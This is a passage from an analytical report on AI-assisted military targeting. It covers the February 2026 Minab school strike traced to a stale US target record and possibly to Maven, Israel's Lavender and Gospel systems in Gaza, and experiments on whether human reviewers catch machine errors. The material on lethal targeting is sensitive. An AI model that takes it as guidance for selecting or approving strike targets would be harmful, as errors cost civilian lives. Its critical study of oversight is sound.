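An artillery unit that receives more targets will run out of shells sooner, so faster targeting moves the delay to ammunition supply. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore propose adding supply planning to the Smart System. Planners currently forecast what units will need, collect reports of what they have, write an order and arrange delivery. The system could estimate demand from the list of planned targets it already holds. With reliable figures for stocks and transport, it could also keep a draft order up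 to date for a commander to review and send, and then propose delivery routes.

Cougaar's developers had similar aims for fuel more than 20 years earlier. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think data is now a bigger obstacle than software. The Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and much of the information is kept in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

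Their more ambitious proposal concerns the 72-hour air tasking cycle, which produces each day's orders for military aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of them saw the cycle repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who wanted to strike targets that had suddenly become urgent.

| Stage | Hours before flights begin | Proposed role for software |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | None in this proposal |
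| Choose and rank targets | 60 to 36 | Maintain one current list for every headquarters |
| Match weapons, aircraft and crews to targets | 48 to 18 | Gather the data and draft a schedule |
| Write the orders | 18 to 12 | Generate the documents for people to check |

Adding a target late is hard because one change affects many others. An aircraft sent to a new target may need a different tanker to refuel it, and that tanker may already be supporting another mission. Software could work through these consequences and offer planners several options. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to draft an allocation in minutes. With review, they expect the whole process to take perhaps a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 now. They would leave the choice of weapons and the detailed planning of each attack to experienced people.

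They write that software could speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. Because the stages overlap, those steps occupy only 48 hours of elapsed time. Even if software completed them instantly, the cycle would still include 12 hours for setting objectives and 12 between issuing the orders and the first flights. Cutting it below a day would mean changing those parts as well.

The proposal draws on the software that companies such as FedEx and UPS use to schedule parcel deliveries. The mathematics is similar, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accept that UPS does not have to operate under fire. Many targets also stay valid for less time than a delivery address. If commanders could swap dozens of targets into the next day's plan, staff would have to confirm within the same day that each was still lawful to attack.

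The plan would also fail without some ordinary information. In one of their examples, a target requires four missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two available pilots and two suitable aircraft, each of which can carry two of the missiles. The software could assign them the mission, but without the squadron's training records it cannot check whether either pilot is qualified to use the weapon.

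## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and a pharmacy next to it in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once belonged to the base, and the US military's target records still listed it as part of the base.

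Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure in April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Fifteen of the children were six years old, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian officials told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Egypt Independent cites an Iranian state media toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor, the UN investigators and Airwars agree closely, so about 157 is the best current estimate. Early reports often described a girls' school, but the prosecutor's list includes 73 boys and 47 girls.

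ProPublica reported that President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran". The physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, cites video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school and photographs of fragments that experts matched to the same type of missile. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. In May, Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. As of October, the administration had not formally accepted responsibility.

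### How the school stayed on the target list

The building changed from military to civilian use between 2013 and 2016. According to Just Security, a fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The site also gained blue and pink walls and a playing field marked out on the tarmac. These changes were visible in satellite images, and the school's online presence went back years.

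According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an American intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019. But the analyst used a tool that was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database, the official store of information on possible targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its replacement is years late. Analysts looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

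The problem went well beyond one building. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a documentary interview with a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon agency that runs the database. The analyst said staff were supposed to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, but records went much longer without review and managers accepted this. On that schedule, staff should have re-examined the Minab building, which had become a school by 2016, at least once before the war. However, the analyst also said the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of several hundred thousand potential targets in Iran, so the schedule may never have applied to that building.

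The size of the list helps explain why it went out of date. If it held 200,000 sites, checking each one every five years would mean checking about 110 a day. That workload is a good reason both to use software to look for changes and to distrust any entry without a recent date.

Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, set the missiles' coordinates using DIA data that listed the building as part of the base. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, an early New York Times account of the military's preliminary inquiry, reported that investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

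### Several reviews of the same record

The target should have gone through several checks after that. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looks odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested this comparison in Minab.

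US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder describes this step as optional. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign.

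Military lawyers also review targets, but as Just Security points out, a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would have had no reason to object. The file described the target as an IRGC naval building, which is lawful to attack.

Repeated review is much less useful when every reviewer relies on the same record. Suppose three reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten. If they use independent evidence, all three will miss the same wrong target only once in 1,000. But if they all check the coordinates against the same stale entry, each can correctly confirm that the missiles are aimed at the building on file without noticing that the entry is out of date, so the second and third reviews add almost nothing.

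Later reports raise the possibility that senior officers knew the files were old. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources are anonymous, and a warning that target files are old does not identify a particular building as a school. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the Pentagon had ignored the analyst's concerns. The Decoder, however, reports that the 2019 note never reached commanders. The discrepancy matters for any decision about blame, because ignoring a warning is a different failure from never receiving it.

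### What part did AI play?

The first detailed account, reported by Albergotti in March, blamed people. It relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who described the base as a "deliberate" target, meaning that planners had chosen it in advance from a list built up over decades. They said that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, and that analysts had missed or failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

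In September Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), they found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (Ardent, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his opinion of how such strikes work, and he did not claim first-hand knowledge of this one.

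The two accounts are compatible. The building's military label dates from its time as part of the base, which ended before Project Maven began in 2017, so Maven did not create the original error, but it could have helped the error persist. Just Security suggested in March that if Maven had imported the old label without checking it, it might have "laundered" the mistake by giving it a false air of analytical confidence. An officer looking at a map with live aircraft positions and that morning's weather may not think to check whether a label is ten years old.

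"Overreliance" could describe several failures. Planners may have accepted a recommendation without looking at the evidence. They may have expected the software to warn them about old data when it had no such function. Or commanders may have assigned too few analysts because they thought software could do the work. Better training might help with the first problem and a clear display of each record's age with the second, but neither would make up for a shortage of analysts.

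Woodcock and Dorsey place more weight on speed. They argue that AI systems remove "friction", the delays that give people time to doubt and check a target. They cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds, and that Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of them. They do not show that Grok proposed the school. Speed is also a weaker explanation for a fixed site attacked on the first morning than for a target that appeared during the fighting, because planners could have checked the site long before the war. Their argument is stronger for the final review, when staff had to recheck a very long list in a day or two.

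Understaffing may have mattered as much as lack of time. Representative Thomas Massie's resolution to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accuses him of having "dismantled the Department's civilian-harm mitigation infrastructure" before the strike. The resolution, which DeCamp quotes, also objects to the removal of the most senior military lawyers. The officials cited by Bloomberg partly support the accusation, as they list staffing cuts among the causes. Nobody has shown publicly which of the lost staff would have caught the error, but people whose job is to look for civilians near targets would have been more likely than most to search for a school.

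Some of the shortage predates Hegseth's cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who founded Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

### The duty to verify

The rule of precautions requires only feasible checks, and feasibility depends on the time and resources available. The target of this strike was a fixed building, and the planners had years to examine it and access to commercial satellite images. Just Security concludes that using such old intelligence is "difficult to reconcile" with the duty to verify. Human Rights Watch (2026) also treats reliance on outdated data as a possible failure to take precautions.

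If a final check of one target against recent images and a public map takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Twenty-one people working 12 hours a day could finish in two days. The half-hour is a guess, and some sites would need much longer. But a military able to launch a campaign of this size could probably have found the staff to do this basic check for each planned target.

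Central Command could not rely on the DIA alone to check the target. Just Security places the likely failure in target development, the second of six phases in the US targeting cycle. In that phase, US doctrine requires officers to review current intelligence from all sources instead of relying on how a target was labelled earlier. The commander who approves the strike shares that responsibility.

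Applying the proportionality rule would not have revealed the error. If planners believed the building was an empty military facility, they would have expected little or no civilian harm, and almost any military advantage would have outweighed it. Software that calculated blast damage perfectly would have produced the same wrong answer, because it would have used the wrong number of people inside.

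It is also unclear whether anyone reconsidered the attack once it had begun. Just Security describes three missiles, Airwars refers to at least two, and Erfan to two. In Just Security's account, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile and telephoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If the launch crew had programmed every missile in advance, there may have been no human decision between the first explosion and the next. If someone could have watched the first impact and stopped the others, investigators need to establish what that person saw.

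### Mistake, recklessness or war crime

A strike can break the law of war without being a war crime. Striking a school violates the rule of distinction because a school is not a military target. The United States qualifies this rule for commanders who act on a reasonable, good-faith belief, so in its view the strike's legality depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the old label. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. On the facts known in March, Just Security thought the strike fell well short of that. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

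The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September, concluding that there were "reasonable grounds" to consider the strike an indiscriminate attack and a US war crime (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission found that US forces had aimed at the school building, and it rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. The United States did not reply to the mission's three letters, according to Shalev.

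Proving that US forces targeted the building does not prove that they knew children were inside. If the stale database entry led planners to believe that the building was a barracks, the missiles could still have hit exactly the building they chose.

Much of the legal disagreement is about conduct that falls between knowingly attacking a school and making an honest mistake. In March Amnesty International (2026) argued that the attack might have been reckless and that, if so, the authorities should investigate it as a war crime. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly argue that using information known to be outdated is closer to reckless disregard for civilians than to an accident. Both arguments depend on what the people responsible knew about the age of their data, not on whether anyone wanted to hit a school.

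The later reports of warnings matter because Just Security thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The 2019 note is specific but may never have reached them. The warnings described to CNN may have reached senior officials, but they appear to have been general. The mission's "reasonable grounds" standard is also lower than the one a criminal court would need for a conviction.

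Iran's conduct raises a separate legal question. The blog that published Boothby (2026), *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, noted questions about why Iran would place a school next to a base. Amnesty called on Iran to move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Even if Iran failed in its duty to do so, the United States still had to verify its target.

### More checking by software

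Central Command has since tightened its procedures, partly by using more AI. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also use more public information and must do more to review and update planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

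These changes directly address the error in Minab. Software that compared the old entry with a public map or a recent photograph would have had a good chance of finding the school. It can check thousands of sites without fatigue, and a false alarm takes up only an analyst's time.

The new checks could also create false confidence. In an invented example, 10 sites on a list of 1,000 have become civilian. The software flags eight of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 990, or about 5 per cent. Analysts can manage 58 flags, but the remaining two civilian sites are among the 942 that the software has not flagged. If staff treat those 942 as verified, the two sites may get less attention than they did before the upgrade. Any checker that misses some errors has this problem, and it gets worse if commanders use the checker to justify employing fewer analysts.

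Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases it draws from. If it flags a building as a school, a person still has to change the official entry. Otherwise another headquarters, or another program that reads the database directly, can use the same wrong entry. A very similar failure occurred in 2019, when the correct information was in one system and the people choosing targets relied on another.

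### The unpublished review

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. An officer from outside Central Command later took over the investigation. According to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, this officer submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told colleagues the review would stay private until after the 3 November elections, though officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

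Outside analysts have had to work without it. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), published in mid-November, is the first part of a new legal assessment. Public evidence of what happened at the school is strong, but evidence of what happened inside the Pentagon is much weaker and comes mostly from unnamed officials.

| Question | Public evidence | What the review could settle |
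|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | Video, missile fragments and Cooper's testimony | Whether the United States formally accepts responsibility |
| Why was the entry wrong? | Satellite images of the changes; press accounts of the 2019 note | Who saw the note and why nobody updated the entry |
| Did anyone vet the target? | Descriptions of usual practice | Who checked it, when, and with which images |
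| What did Maven do? | Officials' accounts to Bloomberg, which other outlets summarised | Whether it recommended the site and what its users saw |
| Did staffing cuts matter? | Unnamed officials and the impeachment resolution | Which checks lapsed because nobody was there to do them |

A finding of "overreliance on AI" would be hard to assess without the underlying records, because after a disaster officers have reason to blame the software and its makers have reason to blame the data. The most useful evidence would be the target's file as it appeared on the day of approval, including the date of its most recent photograph, any warning on the screen and how long each reviewer had the file open.

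## Whether human approval catches machine errors: Lavender and the experiments

Analysts looked at the building in Minab several times before the strike, but nobody corrected its record. In Gaza, the Israeli military used software to propose thousands of targets. Military rules required an intelligence analyst to check each one, but accounts of how carefully analysts did this differ sharply.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when a Hamas-led attack killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Two Israeli systems then drew most of the attention. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people.

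A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes the Gospel as a layer on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One of them looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the software produced 100 a day. By early November 2023, the military had reported that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

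Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, adds two kinds of target to the rockets and tunnels on the list: the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas.

According to the London defence institute RUSI, the Israeli military's stated goal is a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A match is good evidence if the analyst reaches a view before seeing the software's answer, but an analyst who starts from that answer and looks for reasons to agree will usually produce a match too. One source, whom Common Dreams quotes from an earlier investigation, compared the work to a factory and said "there is no time to delve deep into the target".

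### From a score to a list

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reports that the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their phone or address.

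Human Rights Watch believes Lavender used "positive unlabelled learning". Developers give the software examples of known militants and a large population whose status nobody has checked, and the software looks for people who resemble the examples. Without a comparable set of confirmed civilians, it is hard to measure how often the software mistakes a civilian for a militant. War also makes address and phone data less reliable, because displaced families move and people lend each other phones.

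Someone must set a threshold to turn scores into a target list. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the military lowered the threshold on days it ran short of targets. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people. The following invented figures, for a population of 100,000 that includes 2,000 militants, show what lowering a threshold can do.

| Minimum score | Militants listed | Civilians listed | Civilians as a share of the list | Civilians as a share of those just added |
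|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% | n/a |
| 80 | 1,500 | 500 | 25% | 44% |
| 70 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 53% | 83% |

A test of the list at a threshold of 90 would show that the software was correct about 91 per cent of the time. If officers then lowered the threshold to 80, they would add 900 people, 400 of them civilians, and the 91 per cent figure would no longer apply to the list they were using.

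Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90 per cent as affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved it for large-scale use. Abraham does not report which threshold the staff tested, or whether they repeated the test after lowering it.

If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be between about 7 and 13 per cent from sampling error alone. On a list of 37,000, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly identified. The definition of "affiliated" may matter more than sampling error. Hamas ran Gaza's police and civil defence as well as an armed wing, and a source who worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would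 have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

### What the reviewers did

In Abraham's account, officers had to confirm that a suspected junior militant was male, but did not have to examine the intelligence behind his score. They could check by listening to the target's voice, and a woman's voice meant an error because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human". He said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, whose voice would pass the check. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, so a misidentification also endangered the rest of the household.

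The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and denies that it is a list of people whom forces may attack. IDF rules require an analyst to assess the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target and an operational commander to decide on the strike.

The description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that scored people by their similarity to known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also stressed that people made the final decision. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another product of the same technology.

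The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation supports parts of both accounts. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post in a footnote that calls the reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect".

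That goes further than the Post's evidence. Its sources also said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one when the war began. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no corroboration. One source said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. This matches what Abraham's sources described.

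The accounts therefore disagree mainly about how common the quick checks were. Practice probably varied between units, periods and ranks of target. One of Abraham's sources defended the system by arguing that officers should save their time for senior commanders and accept a margin of error for junior militants. Most of the evidence on both sides is anonymous, as Fortune (2024) noted about Abraham's sources. The military's statement explains what its rules require but gives no figures for how long analysts took or how many recommendations they rejected.

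### How many errors get through

Even if the reported figures are accurate, the harm depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. If a list has *N* entries, a share *e* of them are wrong and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, they approve *N × e × (1 − d)* wrong entries. A list of 37,000 with a 10 per cent error rate contains 3,700 wrong entries before review.

| Share of wrong entries caught | Wrong entries approved | Share of the approved list that is wrong |
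|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,700 | 10.0% |
| 25% | 2,775 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 5.3% |
| 75% | 925 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 370 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 37 | 0.1% |

The table assumes that reviewers approve every correct entry. If they wrongly rejected 5 per cent of those, 1,665 militants would drop off the list. The figures also count approvals rather than deaths, and the military did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked.

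Checking that a voice is male can catch a wrong entry only if the person is a woman. If women made up a fifth of 3,700 wrong entries, the check would catch 740 and miss 2,960, however carefully the officer listened.

Checking 37,000 entries at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. More thorough checks of half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, which 300 people working 12 hours a day could finish in just over five days. At five hours per entry, the same people would need 51 days. The real times would be longer, because the soldiers at the target centre had other work and the list kept changing. These figures suggest that the military could have given every entry a half-hour check within a few weeks, though perhaps not at the pace its commanders wanted; B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets.

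More time to review helps only if the reviewer has evidence that could expose the mistake. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard watches the video, sees no weapon and dismisses the alert. A Lavender score is harder to check because it may combine hundreds of weak signals, and no single picture or recording would show that the score is wrong.

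A soldier told the Post about a tool with a similar weakness. It estimated whether civilians had left about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided that number by the district's usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

If 800 phones are connected in a district of 4,000 residents, the formula gives 20 per cent and the display turns green. But if another 1,200 people are still there, including children without phones and adults whose batteries have run out, the true figure is 50 per cent. The commander can confirm that 20 per cent is below the 25 per cent threshold without knowing how many people are in the building.

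### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

In experiments, researchers know when the machine's advice is wrong, so they can measure how often people catch the errors, which the accounts from Gaza don't allow. Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest such experiments in 2022, with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and published it in 2024. Participants who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those who knew almost nothing about it tended to distrust it.

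Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds under a time limit of seven or ten seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. They answered, received advice and could then change their answer.

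The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
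| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two sets of rates for how often participants changed their answers, and doesn't explain why they differ. In both sets, cadets changed their answers much less often than civilians. The comparisons by type of adviser use the lower set, which comes from the main text.

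Both groups responded in much the same way to an AI adviser as to a human one. The description of the adviser's testing mattered to the cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. The cadets could not have known this, and their response was sensible, but it also means that a false claim about testing would probably have influenced them.

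The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice from the AI. Part of that gap may reflect skill at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, close to the result of guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

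Their finding on algorithm aversion is weaker. They report that participants in both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the paper's total of 516 appears to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI and the cadet agreed. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice.

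The AI was right in about half of those rounds. If cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of all the rounds, they failed to follow it in nearly nine out of ten rounds in which the AI was right. The most likely explanation is that most of them had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment is therefore useful evidence on automation bias but weak evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

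It also does not show that training made the cadets more careful. The researchers did not assign anyone to West Point at random, and after they controlled for other differences, a participant's background in AI did not predict errors. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to far more people. Cadets are also students, and taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit is very different from working a night shift in a target centre.

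The order of the steps also matters, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a target list puts the machine's answer first. Participants could also see the wings and tail for themselves. The cadets' 8.3 per cent therefore does not prove that officers would catch more than 90 per cent of the errors on a list like Lavender's. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a target that the software has failed to flag.

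### Approving strikes in a simulation

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to the real task in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), using a replica of a military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm.

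*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch its mistakes, because a lower approval rate can result from rejecting bad targets, good ones or both. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed targets are correct. A reviewer who rejects 20 at random will seem sceptical, but about 18 of the rejected targets will be correct and only two will be wrong.

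The same caution applies to explanations. If more detail makes people approve AI-based strikes as readily as those based on human intelligence, they trust the AI more, but whether their judgement has improved depends on whether they still reject the wrong strikes.

People may also pay little attention to the software. The Australian Army Research Centre reports on an experiment that recorded how participants behaved in realistic simulations involving lethal force. Its findings suggest that people do not always take an AI tool's data into account, although most researchers assume they do. If so, an officer might reach the right decision without any help from the software, or miss a correct warning from it.

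These experimental findings do not refute the accounts from Gaza, because the participants in *Black Box Warfare* could decide for themselves, whereas Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction. If standing procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology. Training officers to be sceptical would do little to fix this, and it would be hard to blame an officer who approved a wrong target under such procedures.

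### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two air defence incidents show how people can fail in opposite directions. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the ship's Aegis combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. But the US Navy's investigation found that the system's records showed the aircraft climbing, while operators reported that it was descending towards the ship. They also reported a military identification code that the system had not recorded from the airliner. The crew may have misread the correct data or never taken it in, rather than considered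 and disbelieved it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence crews made the opposite mistake. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the operators had about a minute to decide. In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile.

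A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad, and that training had not prepared the operators for false alarms. The Defense Science Board later found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software and run it largely in automatic mode. As in Gaza, some of the operators' trust came from the organisation, though it looks like individual bias.

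Each crew needed a quick way to check the specific information it was acting on, because general advice to trust the machine more, or less, could not have prevented both kinds of accident. On the *Vincennes*, the operators could have corrected their reports with a clear display of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado lacked its full communications equipment. With a better link to headquarters, its crew might have learned that friendly aircraft were returning through the area.

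### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported approach is to design the work so that people have to check the software's output themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to engage critically with that output and verify it independently. For a target list, an analyst could examine the evidence and record a judgement before seeing the score. This takes longer than confirming a recommendation, so armed forces would lose some of the speed they buy the software for.

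Explanations have a mixed record. *Black Box Warfare* found that they reduced aversion, and its abstract reports that participants evaluated the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. But the review by Romeo and Conti found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation that lists three reasons for a high score may persuade an analyst without giving the analyst a way to check them. A link to the original intercept, with its date and the reason for attributing the phone to the person being scored, would be more useful.

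More accurate software makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a list of 37,000 entries is 90 per cent accurate, 3,700 are wrong, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of those errors approve 740. If accuracy rises to 98 per cent, only 740 entries are wrong, but reviewers who relax and catch none of them still approve 740.

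The evidence that training helps is promising but limited. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit, and the Patriot cases suggest that crews should practise with false alarms as well as real threats. A stronger test would randomly assign serving officers to different courses and measure how often they followed wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice.

People also need to know when they are relying on a machine. According to the Post, Israeli analysts could look up the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a target came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew. Labelling the source would take little effort, though the experiments give little reason to think a label would be enough.

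Armed forces could also measure how well their reviewers perform. Airport security systems sometimes insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly add 100 known errors to a target list during an exercise and count how many its staff approve. It would also have to count the correct targets they reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

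## Language models as advisers in war games and planning staffs

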